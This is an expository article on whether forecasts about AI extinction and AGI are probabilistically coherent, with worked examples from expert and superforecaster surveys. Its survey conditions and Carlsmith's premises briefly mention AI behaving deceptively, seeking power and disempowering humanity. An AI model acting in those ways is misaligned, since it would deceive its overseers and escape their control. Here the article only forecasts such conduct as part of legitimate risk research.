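# Incoherence between conditional and unconditional AI forecasts

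## What the law of total probability requires of AI forecasts

An unconditional forecast is the probability a person gives to an outcome without assuming anything else. A conditional forecast is the probability they give to it assuming that some other event does, or does not, happen. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) ask for both. They may ask how likely it is that AI causes human extinction by 2100, how likely it is that developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) by 2070, and how likely such an extinction is if AGI arrives by 2070 and if it does not. Three of these four answers usually determine the fourth, and the forecasts are incoherent if the forecaster's fourth answer is different.

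### The law and a worked example

U is the outcome of interest, here extinction caused by AI by 2100, and C is the condition, here AGI by 2070. The unconditional forecast is P(U), and the conditional forecasts are P(U|C) and P(U|not C). P(U|C) is the probability of U given only that C turns out to be true, so the difference between the two conditional forecasts does not necessarily measure C's causal effect on U.

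Extinction can happen in a future where AGI arrived by 2070 or in a future where it did not. No future belongs to both groups, so P(U) = P(U and C) + P(U and not C). By the definition of conditional probability, P(U and C) equals P(C)P(U|C): the share of futures with AGI, times the share of those in which extinction follows. The same holds for the futures without AGI. Putting the two together gives the law of total probability:

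P(U) = P(C)P(U|C) + P(not C)P(U|not C)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the two conditional forecasts, so P(U) must lie between them. If the two forecasts differ, P(U) can equal one of them only when P(C) is 0 or 1.

Now take an invented forecaster who gives AGI by 2070 a 30% chance. This person puts extinction at 10% if AGI arrives by then and at 2% if it does not. Asked separately about extinction with nothing assumed, the forecaster says 2%. Each answer looks sensible by itself. But consider what the first three imply about 1,000 equally likely futures:

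| | Extinction | No extinction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| No AGI by 2070 | 14 | 686 | 700 |
| All futures | 44 | 956 | 1,000 |

Extinction occurs in 44 futures out of 1,000, so the implied P(U) is 4.4%, more than twice the stated figure.

The forecaster cannot repair this by adjusting only P(U|not C), the hardest of the four probabilities to think about. The futures with AGI include 30 extinctions, or 3% of all futures, but the forecaster put the total probability of extinction at only 2%. Keeping the other three answers would require 0.02 = 0.03 + 0.7 × P(U|not C), which gives P(U|not C) an impossible value of about −1.4%. Raising P(U) to 4.4% would restore consistency. So would lowering P(C) to zero, or lowering P(U|C) to 2%, though the latter would imply that AGI makes no difference to the risk. The law does not determine which of these changes the forecaster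 should make.

The general definition is that a set of forecasts is coherent when some single probability distribution could produce all of it. Predd and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, state it for a list of events: the numbers are coherent just in case some probability measure assigns exactly those numbers to those events. The table above is such a distribution for the answers 30%, 10%, 2% and 4.4%. No table exists for 30%, 10%, 2% and 2%. (The traditional reason for caring is that an opponent could offer the incoherent forecaster a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.)

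### When nobody asks for P(U|not C)

The full equation needs four numbers, and some surveys collect three. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, wanted to find out which earlier events would most change people's minds about AI extinction. They surveyed 11 experts and eight superforecasters, people with top records of accuracy in past tournaments, mostly on short-range questions. For each candidate event they asked for P(C) and P(U|C), along with the respondent's P(U). With P(U|not C) missing, the equation cannot fail outright, because one can always solve it for the missing number. What can happen is that the solution is negative, as it was above. The test is therefore an inequality:

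P(U) ≥ P(C)P(U|C)

McCaslin and colleagues built a strict version of this bound into their survey, which prompted respondents to revise any answers that broke it.

The one-sided bound is a much weaker test than the full equation. If the invented forecaster had said 3.5% instead of 2%, the answer would have cleared the 3% floor, and only the fourth number, P(U|not C), would have exposed the conflict with the 4.4% that the full equation gives. P(U) also cannot exceed P(C)P(U|C) + P(not C), but that ceiling is 73% in the example and hardly ever matters for rare outcomes. A survey that finds few violations of the one-sided bound is therefore weaker evidence of coherence than it may seem.

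A second form of the bound is useful for reading published results. Dividing by P(C) shows that P(U|C) can be at most P(U)/P(C), so the relative risk, P(U|C) divided by P(U), can be at most 1/P(C). Only an event that the forecaster thinks unlikely can therefore make the outcome many times as likely. An event with a 30% chance can make it at most 3.3 times as likely, but the invented forecaster's answers make it five times as likely. One of the conditions in *Conditional Trees* was that by 2030 AI systems would shut a substantial share of some country's people out of their assets, elections, housing or the internet. The superforecasters' average relative risk for this condition was 13.4. An individual with exactly that figure could coherently give the condition a chance of at most about 7.5%.

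### Chains of premises

Arguments about AI risk often pass through several conditions in a row. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the case for catastrophe into a series of premises and assigned them conditional probabilities. The chain rule governs such a series. For three premises A1, A2 and A3 it reads:

P(A1 and A2 and A3) = P(A1)P(A2|A1)P(A3|A1 and A2)

The chain rule follows from applying the definition of conditional probability twice. Each factor must be the probability of a premise given that any earlier premises are true. A respondent who instead multiplies the premises' unconditional probabilities will underestimate the probability that all of them are true whenever the premises tend to come true together.

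*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) lists the chain rule and the law of total probability as separate checks, and they need different questions. Testing the chain rule as an equation means asking directly for the probability that all the premises hold, then comparing it with the product of the premises' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier premises. Comparing that product with P(U) gives only the one-sided bound again, with P(C)P(U|C) split into smaller steps. Suppose that three premises get 50%, 40% and 25%, for a product of 5%, and that together they guarantee catastrophe. A forecaster who puts catastrophe at 3% is incoherent, but one who puts it at 8% is not, because catastrophes that happen some other way can account for the remaining three points. Carlsmith calls the estimates he builds from his own premises lower bounds for this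 reason.

Carlsmith also worries that the final probability may depend on how many premises the argument has, since people may be reluctant to call any premise very likely. Lowering each of six premises from 95% to 90% lowers their product from 74% to 53%. Both sets of answers are coherent, so no consistency check would reveal the bias.

### Growth rates and other quantities

Some AI forecasts concern amounts, such as economic growth. If exactly one of several scenarios will occur, the overall mean of the amount equals the mean within each scenario, weighted by that scenario's probability:

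mean(Y) = P(S1) × mean(Y|S1) + P(S2) × mean(Y|S2) + ...

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, report numbers that seem suited to this formula. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked economists, among others, for the probability of each scenario and for growth in US gross domestic product. The economists' average probabilities were 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. Their median forecasts of annual growth in 2030 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% in the three scenarios and 2.5% with no scenario assumed. The average of the three scenario forecasts, weighted by those probabilities, is 2.47%.

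That is a very close fit, and it proves little. Karger and colleagues asked each respondent for a 50th percentile, which is a median, and the formula does not hold for medians. Imagine an economist who is sure that growth will be 2% under slow progress and 6% under rapid progress, and who gives slow progress a 60% chance. The weighted average of the two scenario medians is 3.6%. The overall median is 2%, because growth is 2% in more than half of all futures. This economist has a gap of 1.6 percentage points and has made no mistake. (The group figures raise a further difficulty, since they combine average probabilities with medians taken across respondents.)

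Surveys that collect medians can still be tested for coherence in two ways. First, the overall median must lie within the range of the scenario medians. For example, if growth has at least an even chance of reaching 2% in every scenario, it has at least an even chance of reaching 2% overall. The economists' 2.5% passes this test. Second, surveys can ask for the probability that growth will exceed a threshold, such as 3%. The law of total probability applies exactly to these probabilities.

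### Measuring a violation

The obvious measure is the residual, the stated unconditional forecast minus the implied one. In the example it is 2 − 4.4 = −2.4 percentage points. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), which tests seven language models, uses the difference in log-odds instead. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 2% has log-odds of −3.89 and 4.4% has −3.08, so the residual becomes −0.81, which means the stated odds are a little under half the implied odds.

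For rare outcomes, how serious a violation looks can depend on the scale used to measure it. Potash notes that moving from 1% to 2% counts as much on the log-odds scale as moving from 33% to 50%. In percentage points, the second move is 17 times larger. In *Conditional Trees*, the experts put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 16.8% on average, and the superforecasters put it at 0.25%. Suppose the implied forecast is a quarter of a percentage point above the stated one. If the stated forecast is 16.8%, the log-odds gap is about 0.02, which is negligible. If it is 0.25%, the gap is 0.70, and the implied risk is twice the stated risk.

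Paleka and colleagues object to plain differences for a similar reason. By that measure, a forecaster who gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite is as incoherent as one who gives 89% and 1%, since both pairs add up to ten points more or less than 100%. Paleka and colleagues instead use a measure based on the profit a bettor could guarantee, which makes the second pair more than five times as bad as the first.

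Log-odds also have drawbacks. They are infinite at 0% and 100%, so Potash raised answers below 1% to 1% and lowered those above 99% to 99%. This was harmless in a test whose questions had true probabilities between 10% and 90%, but it would turn extinction forecasts of 0.25% and 0.5% both into 1%, and the contradiction would vanish. Log-odds also magnify rounding errors near the extremes. A person who says 1% and means 1.4% is off by 0.34, while one who says 50% and means 50.4% is off by less than 0.02. For low-probability outcomes, it seems best to report both scales and check whether rounding alone could explain the gap. In the invented example, an answer of 4% would not be a violation, because 4.4% rounds to 4%. Rounding can't explain the answer of 2%, because even if the forecaster had rounded 29.5% up to 30% and 9.5% up to 10%, the floor would still be 2.8%.

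### What must match before a gap counts

The law applies to one person's beliefs at one time, about one outcome and one condition. Published AI forecasts seldom meet these requirements. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, the median economist gave rapid AI progress a 10% chance. In a separate panel that answered in February and early March 2026, the median economist gave the same scenario 20%. Karger and colleagues think differences in the samples or timing could explain the gap. Someone who took P(C) from one survey and P(U|C) from the other might well find a residual that doesn't reflect any one person's beliefs.

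Differences in definition make forecasts as hard to compare as differences in date. McCaslin and colleagues defined extinction as a world population below 5,000 at some time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. Carlsmith put the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%. Existential catastrophe also includes futures in which people survive and permanently lose control of their prospects. The superforecasters, at 0.25%, disagree with him, but the two figures are not incoherent in the sense at issue here. Even when the outcome is the same, a catastrophe by 2070 is also a catastrophe by 2100, so coherence requires only that the probability for 2100 be at least as high as the probability for 2070.

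The two conditions must also cover every possibility. "If AGI arrives by 2070" and "if AGI never arrives" do not, since AGI might arrive in 2085. A forecaster who answers both questions has therefore not supplied the P(U|not C) that the equation requires.

### Coherent forecasts that are wrong

Forecasts can meet all these conditions, satisfy the law exactly and still be far from the truth. In one of Potash's test items, a model must judge from news reports whether a fictional textile plant will close. The correct answers follow from figures in the question. A certain newspaper has a 0.258 chance of being a careful source, and the chance of closure is 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall chance of closure is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. A model that answered 0.5 to every question would be coherent, since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, but every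 answer would be wrong. *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) explains that coherence means a set of assessments respects one common probability law, whether or not that law matches events.

Potash could score accuracy separately because every item had a known answer. Whether extinction will happen by 2100 is not yet known, and coherent forecasts of 0.25% and 16.8% pass the same tests. Incoherence is more informative than coherence because it means at least one forecast is wrong. Whatever the right probability is, the log-odds residual cannot exceed the error of the stated forecast plus the error of the implied one. For the forecaster who answered 30%, 10%, 2% and 2%, those two errors must add up to at least 0.81, but the size of each is unknown.

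## What theory says incoherence costs, and how averaging creates it

Two standard accounts describe what a forecaster loses by holding incoherent forecasts such as 30%, 10%, 2% and 2%. The loss is in money if the forecaster bets on the numbers, and in accuracy if someone later scores them. Both accounts concern a single person, but published AI forecasts are usually averages over several people, and an average can be incoherent even when each person's forecasts are coherent.

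### The betting argument

The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the argument in passing in the 1920s, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti later made it a foundation of his theory of probability. It treats a probability as a price. Someone who gives AGI by 2070 a 30% chance should consider $30 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by then, and be equally willing to buy or sell it at that price. A conditional forecast is the price of a ticket that is refunded if the condition fails, so that nobody wins or loses anything in that case. This is de Finetti's definition, as restated in *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014).

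A bookmaker can now offer the forecaster three deals, all at the forecaster's own prices:

- The forecaster sells, for $20, a ticket that pays $1,000 if AI causes extinction by 2100.
- The forecaster buys, for $100, a ticket that pays $1,000 if AI causes extinction by 2100, with a full refund if AGI does not arrive by 2070.
- The forecaster buys, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2070.

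| Future | Extinction ticket (sold) | Refundable ticket (bought) | AGI ticket (bought) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, extinction | −$980 | +$900 | +$70 | −$10 |
| AGI, no extinction | +$20 | −$100 | +$70 | −$10 |
| No AGI, extinction | −$980 | $0 | −$30 | −$1,010 |
| No AGI, no extinction | +$20 | $0 | −$30 | −$10 |

The forecaster loses at least $10 in every future. Together, the two purchases cost $30 and pay $1,000 if both AGI and extinction occur. The forecaster has therefore paid more for a bet on the narrower event than they charged for a bet on the wider one.

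These deals leave out the fourth forecast, P(U|not C). Suppose the bookmaker also sells the forecaster a $20 ticket that pays $1,000 on extinction and is refunded if AGI arrives, and cuts the AGI ticket to $24 for a payout of $80. The forecaster then loses exactly $24 in all four futures, which is the residual of 2.4 percentage points applied to $1,000. A forecaster who said 3.5% for extinction would lose $9 to the four deals, but no combination of the first three kinds of ticket could guarantee a loss. This follows from a converse theorem, proved independently by Lehman and Kemeny in 1955, that no finite set of bets loses money for certain if the prices obey the laws of probability. The exception is a condition with probability zero, which, as Schervish and colleagues note, places no restriction on the forecast that depends on it, since the bookmaker would always refund the ticket.

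Incoherent forecasters don't necessarily lose money. They can decline to bet, and nobody could collect on extinction anyway. Reversing every deal would also give the forecaster a certain gain of $24. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* rejects the idea that incoherence is a problem because of the losses it leads to. It finds a better reading in Ramsey, on which the bets expose an inconsistency in how the person values things. The forecaster values a payout of $1,000 in the event of extinction at $20 when it comes as a single ticket, but at $44 when someone assembles it from parts. A philanthropist who used these forecasts to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction could reach two different budgets, depending on how an adviser put the question.

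This reading also assumes that a package of bets is worth the sum of its parts. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. Without being confused about any probability, this person might accept either of two $2 bets but refuse both together, because losing both would leave nothing for the fare. The assumption still seems mild for small stakes and four forecasts about the same two events.

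### The scoring argument

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known. Under the Brier rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The rule is proper, meaning that people minimise their expected penalty by stating what they believe. Someone who believes 60% and says 65% raises their expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.2425. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead, the same exaggeration would lower the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47.

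Joel Predd and his co-authors proved the central result in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. Under any proper scoring rule whose penalty varies continuously with the forecast, every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative with a lower total penalty however events turn out. No coherent set has such an alternative. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) replaced continuity with a weaker condition and proved it optimal.

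The theorem concerns unconditional events, but de Finetti had already defined a version for conditional forecasts under the Brier rule, in which the penalty for P(U|C) counts only if C happens. In the running example, the coherent rival that gives the largest guaranteed improvement is 29.904% for AGI, 8.804% for extinction given AGI, 0.804% for extinction without it, and 3.196% for extinction overall. The total penalties are:

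| Future | 30%, 10%, 2%, 2% | Coherent rival |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, extinction | 2.2604 | 2.2601 |
| AGI, no extinction | 0.5004 | 0.5001 |
| No AGI, extinction | 2.0108 | 2.0105 |
| No AGI, no extinction | 0.0908 | 0.0905 |

Geometry explains why such a rival always exists. Take three unconditional events: AGI, extinction, and both together. Each possible future is a list of three 1s and 0s, and the coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of those lists. They fill a tetrahedron with the four possible futures at its corners. An incoherent forecast is a point outside the tetrahedron. Moving it to the nearest point of the tetrahedron brings it closer to all four corners, so its squared error shrinks whichever future occurs. Other proper scoring rules replace ordinary distance with a different measure. In *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024)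 state the general result that the guaranteed improvement is at least as large as the distance the forecast moves, on that rule's own measure.

For rare outcomes that improvement may be tiny, especially under the Brier rule. Suppose someone puts "AGI and extinction" at 3% and extinction at 2%. Under the Brier rule the guaranteed improvement is 0.00005, the same as for someone who puts them at 51% and 50%. Under the logarithmic rule, where the penalty is the natural logarithm of one over the probability given to what happened, the guaranteed improvement is about 0.001 for the first person and 0.0001 for the second.

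The theorem also doesn't show which number was wrong. The rival set of forecasts above changes all four numbers because of the shape of the scoring rule, not because of anything about AGI. If 10% was the right value for P(U|C), the rival makes that number worse while improving the total score. The obvious repair is to raise P(U) to 4.4% and leave the rest alone. That makes the forecasts coherent but doesn't guarantee a better score, because the penalty for P(U) rises from 0.0004 to 0.0019 if extinction does not occur.

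### Must people with limited reasoning power be coherent?

Full coherence requires certainty about every logical truth, including theorems a person has never seen proved. Someone who knows that a mathematical statement is either provable or refutable, but has no idea which, may sensibly give it a probability of 50%. That answer is incoherent, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it reflects the person's evidence better than a blind guess of 0% or 100% would. For most people, trying to remove all such inconsistencies would be hopeless and a poor use of time.

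One reply is that coherence is a standard for ideal reasoners. Another is that coherence is one ideal among several, so a person can manage their opinions as well as their circumstances allow and still be incoherent. On either view, incoherence is still a defect in how the person evaluates options, even if it is no reason to call them irrational.

How far limited reasoning power excuses an AI forecaster's incoherence depends on the size of the task. Thirty yes-or-no questions about AI have more than a billion possible combinations of answers, and nobody can check their beliefs against a distribution over all of them. But applying the law of total probability to one condition takes only two multiplications and an addition. Limited reasoning power may explain why someone missed the conflict between 2% and 4.4%, but it is a weak reason to keep both numbers after somebody has pointed it out.

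### How coherent people make an incoherent group

Suppose two hypothetical forecasters, Anna and Ben, are both coherent. Anna thinks AGI by 2070 is unlikely but would be very dangerous. Ben expects AGI by then and thinks it makes no difference to the risk.

| | P(C) | P(U\|C) | P(U\|not C) | Stated P(U) | Implied P(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 41% | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Ben | 90% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
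| Mean | 50% | 21% | 1% | 3% | 11% |

The averages imply an 11% chance of extinction, but the average stated chance is 3%. They even fail the one-sided test, since 50% × 21% is 10.5%, which is more than 3%. This happens because the mean of a product is generally not the product of the means. Anna puts "AGI and extinction" at 4.1% and Ben puts it at 0.9%, for a mean of 2.5%. Multiplying their averages gives a higher number because it combines Ben's high probability of AGI with Anna's high probability of extinction if AGI comes, and neither of them holds both views.

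When every forecaster is coherent, the residual of the averaged forecasts equals the covariance, across forecasters, between P(C) and the difference P(U|C) − P(U|not C). In this example, it is −8 percentage points. The covariance is negative when forecasters who give C a higher probability tend to give a smaller difference. If all forecasters agree on either P(C) or the difference, the covariance is zero and averaging creates no incoherence.

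### What different pooling rules preserve

A pooling rule is a formula for turning several people's probabilities into one set. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, review the main ones, all of which combine whole probability distributions and not separate survey answers. Linear pooling averages the probability that each person gives to each possible future. Logarithmic pooling, also called geometric pooling, takes the geometric mean for each future and rescales the results to add up to 100%. In Anna and Ben's case there are four futures, and the two rules can be compared with question-by-question averaging:

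| Method | P(C) | P(U\|C) | P(U\|not C) | P(U) | Implied P(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of each answer | 50% | 21% | 1% | 3% | 11% |
| Geometric mean of odds, each answer | 50% | 7.7% | 1% | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| Linear pooling of futures | 50% | 5% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| Logarithmic pooling of futures | 45.3% | 7.7% | 1% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

Both rules that pool whole distributions are coherent because their output is itself a distribution. Neither method that pools question by question is coherent, though in this example the geometric mean of odds leaves a smaller gap than the ordinary mean.

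Linear pooling preserves sums, so the group's P(U), which is the mean of the individual P(U)s, equals its P(U and C) plus its P(U and not C). Conditional forecasts are ratios, so linear pooling in effect weights each person's conditional forecast by that person's P(C) instead of averaging them equally. Ben, who expects AGI, gets nine times Anna's weight, which makes the group's P(U|C) 5%. Anna and Ben would get 21% if they first learned that AGI had arrived and then averaged their views, but 5% if they averaged first and learned it afterwards.

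Logarithmic pooling gives 7.7% in either order, a property that Dietrich and List call external Bayesianity. But the group's P(U) then no longer depends only on the individual P(U)s. When there are more than two possible futures, only linear rules base the group's probability for each event solely on the individuals' probabilities for that event and also leave unanimous opinions unchanged. Linear rules must also use the same weights for every event. Giving an AI engineer more weight on AGI and a biologist more weight on extinction, for example, can produce group probabilities that do not add up.

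A coherent pooled forecast can still misrepresent what the forecasters believe. Suppose two forecasters both think that AGI has no bearing on extinction. One puts AGI at 80% and extinction at 10%, and the other puts them at 20% and 1%. Linear pooling gives extinction a probability of 8.2% with AGI and 2.8% without it. The group appears to think that AGI nearly triples the risk, but only because the member who expects AGI is also the more pessimistic one about extinction. Logarithmic pooling avoids this result, though neither rule preserves independence in every case.

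The choice between linear and logarithmic pooling depends partly on where people's opinions come from. Dietrich and List think linear pooling can be defended as a fair compromise, but not as the best use of evidence. They favour logarithmic pooling when everyone has the same information. They argue that if three experts each reach 90% from separate private evidence, the group should end up above 90%, which neither rule allows.

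Hess and Levine also propose content invariance, which requires that the result not depend on which of several equivalent sets of numbers a person reports. Alongside her 10% for AGI, Anna could report either 41% for extinction given AGI or 4.1% for "AGI and extinction", and the information would be the same. Question-by-question averaging fails this requirement. If Anna and Ben both report the joint probability, the averages imply a P(U|C) of 5% instead of 21%.

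### Averages in the 2024 extinction survey

The same thing happens in published figures. *Conditional Trees*, a 2024 Forecasting Research Institute report by McCaslin and colleagues, gives the superforecasters' mean P(C) and mean relative risk for each of 15 conditions. For one coherent person, the product of the two equals P(C|U), the share of extinction futures in which the condition also comes true, so it cannot exceed 1. For "administrative disempowerment", the earlier example in which AI systems shut people out of their assets or elections, the mean P(C) is 16% and the mean relative risk is 13.4. Their product is 2.1, more than twice that limit.

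One respondent accounts for this. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance and put the risk of extinction at 0.1% overall but 10% if the event happened, a hundredfold increase. These answers are unusual but coherent, with a product of 0.5. The other seven superforecasters gave the event an average chance of 18%, with a mean relative risk of about 1. Without the one respondent, the product of the averages falls from 2.1 to about 0.18. As with Anna and Ben, the person who thought the event least likely also thought it mattered most.

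The six highest products among the superforecasters' 15 conditions are:

| Condition | Mean P(C) | Mean relative risk | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 16% | 13.4 | 2.1 |
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, with an ineffectual response | 6% | 23.2 | 1.4 |
| A leading lab's AI behaves deceptively in a costly incident by 2030 | 32% | 3.2 | 1.02 |
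| Developers shut down a costly power-seeking AI by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 0.91 |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years until 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible by 2030 | 39% | 1.9 | 0.74 |

The other nine products lie between 0.27 and 0.53. Rounding could explain the 1.02 but not the 1.4, and McCaslin and colleagues report that one strong opinion also produced the million-deaths result. They label the P(C) figures for the 2050 and 2070 conditions as geometric means of odds, so those rows mix two kinds of average. The experts' 13 conditions all pass, with a highest product of 0.86. Two of the 28 rows therefore clearly fail, but the rows are averages, so they can't show how often individuals were incoherent.

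Even when the product is below 1, the averages may not describe anyone's view. Someone who held the figures for the power-seeking condition would have to assign 91% of their probability of extinction to worlds where developers had shut down a power-seeking AI. If no shutdown occurred by 2050, this person's extinction forecast would have to fall by about 86%. Some superforecaster may think so, but the averages alone are no reason to believe it.

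McCaslin and colleagues defend using means by arguing that an apparent outlier in a small sample may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is a good reason to keep the unusual respondent, but not to multiply two separately averaged numbers. Their own measure of how informative each condition is avoids this problem because they calculated it for each respondent before averaging. They also warn that average relative risks can give quite a different impression from that measure.

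Published numbers can be coherent and still have this problem. In a follow-up, seven superforecasters gave probabilities for 16 scenarios, covering every combination of four conditions, and for extinction in each scenario. McCaslin and colleagues averaged the scenario probabilities and the extinction probabilities separately, then calculated the group's P(U), 0.94%, from those averages. A figure calculated this way always satisfies the law of total probability, but it need not equal the mean of the individual forecasts. For Anna and Ben, the same procedure would give an extinction risk of 11%, even though the higher of their two forecasts is 5%.

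## What expert surveys and tournaments on AI show

Few published AI forecasts include all the numbers needed to check them against the law of total probability, but three datasets come close. In 2022 and 2023, a group of superforecasters assessed Carlsmith's chain of premises about power-seeking AI. In 2022, participants in a tournament on threats to human survival estimated the risk of extinction from AI, and a follow-up survey asked how AGI would change the estimate. In a 2026 study, Karger and colleagues collected economic forecasts with and without an assumed pace of AI progress. Only the Carlsmith reviews include each person's answers, and only Karger and colleagues checked whether each person's forecasts were coherent.

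### Twenty-one superforecasters and six premises

In September 2022 Good Judgment, a company that runs forecasting tournaments and recruits superforecasters from them, collected reviews of Carlsmith's argument from 21 superforecasters, ten of whom it classed as AI experts. Each gave a probability for six premises, all with a deadline of 2070 and each assuming that the earlier ones hold:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build "APS systems", meaning AI with advanced capabilities that makes plans and understands its strategic situation.
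2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say more than $1 trillion.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

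Each superforecaster also gave a total for existential catastrophe. Under the chain rule, multiplying the six answers gives the probability that all six premises hold. For 13 of the 21 people, the product matches the stated total once rounding is allowed for. Five totals do not match:

| Superforecaster | Answers to premises 1 to 6 | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 67.5%, 72%, 70%, 7%, 5%, 6% | 0.007% | 5% |
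| AI expert 9 | 90%, 80%, 95%, 40%, 15%, 10% | 0.4% | 15% |
| AI expert 10 | 91.5%, 89%, 49%, 0.054%, 29%, 78% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert 1 | 60%, 95%, 50%, 50%, 20%, 98% | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 85%, 95%, 100%, 100%, 20%, 99% | 16% | 12% |

The remaining three people gave no single total to compare. One wrote "less than 1%", one skipped a premise and wrote "well below .5%", and one wrote "20% or around 0%".

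The row for AI expert 10 averages two sets of answers, each based on a different definition of strategic awareness. Averaging alone can create a mismatch, but not one this large. The two answers to premise 4 average 0.054% and the two answers to premise 5 average 29%, so the products of the two premises' answers could average at most about 0.03%.

The 13 matches are weak evidence of coherence, because most of these people probably calculated the total by multiplying their other answers. If so, the matches show only that they multiplied correctly. AI expert 1, for example, put the total at 0.000009%, or about one chance in 11 million, and the product of that person's answers is 0.00001%. Someone estimating the chance of catastrophe directly would be unlikely to arrive at such a number. A real test would need a total that each person had judged separately.

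How many of the five mismatches are violations depends on what the respondents took the total to mean. The heading in Good Judgment's spreadsheet is just "EXISTENTIAL CATASTROPHE". Carlsmith reads the totals as the probability that all six premises are true, which makes all five incoherent. But respondents could have read the heading as catastrophe from AI by any route. In that case, the total only has to be at least as high as the product of the six answers, and only non-expert 6's total is too low. Rounding could explain most of that shortfall. If this person rounded the first five answers up to the nearest five points, and the last to the nearest point, the product of the unrounded answers could be as low as 12.5%.

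On the broader reading, AI expert 4's answers are consistent only if this person assigns 99.9% of the risk to scenarios in which at least one of the six premises is false. A simpler explanation is that some respondents answered a conditional question by mistake. AI expert 4's total of 5% and AI expert 9's total of 15% each match that person's answer to premise 5. The respondent who wrote "20% or around 0%" also answered 20% for premise 6. The number of violations among the 18 usable rows could therefore be anywhere from one to five, and the data don't show which of the five people misunderstood the question.

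### A gap that changed direction

The results look more dramatic in the medians. In September 2022 the median answers to the six premises were 67.5%, 85%, 50%, 30%, 13.5% and 76.5%. Their product is 0.9%, three times the median total of 0.3%. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where these superforecasters and some new ones could work as a team and challenge each other. By the final round in May 2023 the medians were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, for a product of 0.2%. The median total had risen to 1%, nearly five times the product.

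A product of medians need not equal the median of the products, so it would be a mistake to infer that the group first underrated the total and then overrated it. Both can be calculated for September 2022 because the spreadsheet has individual answers for that month. Among the 18 people with usable totals, the median of each person's own product is about 0.2%, and the median stated total is 0.25%, which the spreadsheet shows as 0.3%. Almost all of the apparent gap in September 2022 therefore came from multiplying medians. The same calculation isn't possible for the larger discrepancy in May 2023, because the spreadsheet has no individual answers for that month.

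### Do long chains of premises push estimates down?

Carlsmith's original answers were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. (He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.) Some critics thought 5% was suspiciously low, since it amounts to 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070. They suspected that the confidence came from an error in the method, which they call the multiple-stage fallacy.

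Part of the charge is that people are reluctant, as mentioned earlier, to call any premise very likely. Another part is that they may not fully imagine the earlier premises having come true. Someone judging premise 5 should picture a world in which AI systems have already evaded their makers' control and done a trillion dollars' worth of damage. If they picture today's world instead, their answer may be too low, or it may be too high, since a world that had suffered such damage might be much more alert. Finally, the conclusion can be true when one of the premises is false, so the product of the premises' probabilities leaves out some of the risk.

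Carlsmith accepts that these are real concerns but doesn't think forecasters should stop breaking claims into parts, because an undivided claim can hide how many separate things have to happen for it to be true. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, and also as an argument that catastrophe will not happen, so that readers could see whether the framing changed their answers. He argues that practically any catastrophe of this kind would involve premises 4 to 6, and that premise 1 is easily met, so the catastrophes his argument misses would mainly be ones where premise 2 or 3 is false. For example, researchers might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy them by accident. He doubts that such cases make up more than about half the risk, and says he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for them.

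Decomposition can also correct an error in ordinary forecasting. People asked whether a border clash will lead to war tend to overlook the steps in between, and considering each step rightly lowers their estimates. But listing separate routes to disaster can push estimates too high, because several routes that each sound possible can make the disaster seem likely.

The main question is whether a person's direct estimate or the product of their conditional estimates is closer to the truth, and checking for coherence doesn't answer it. If the critics are right, though, direct estimates should tend to be higher than products. Four of the five mismatches in Good Judgment's data go that way, but this is only slight support because the wording is uncertain and there are so few cases. The survey also asked the superforecasters whether their product differed much from what they would have said directly,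 which is a better way to find out.

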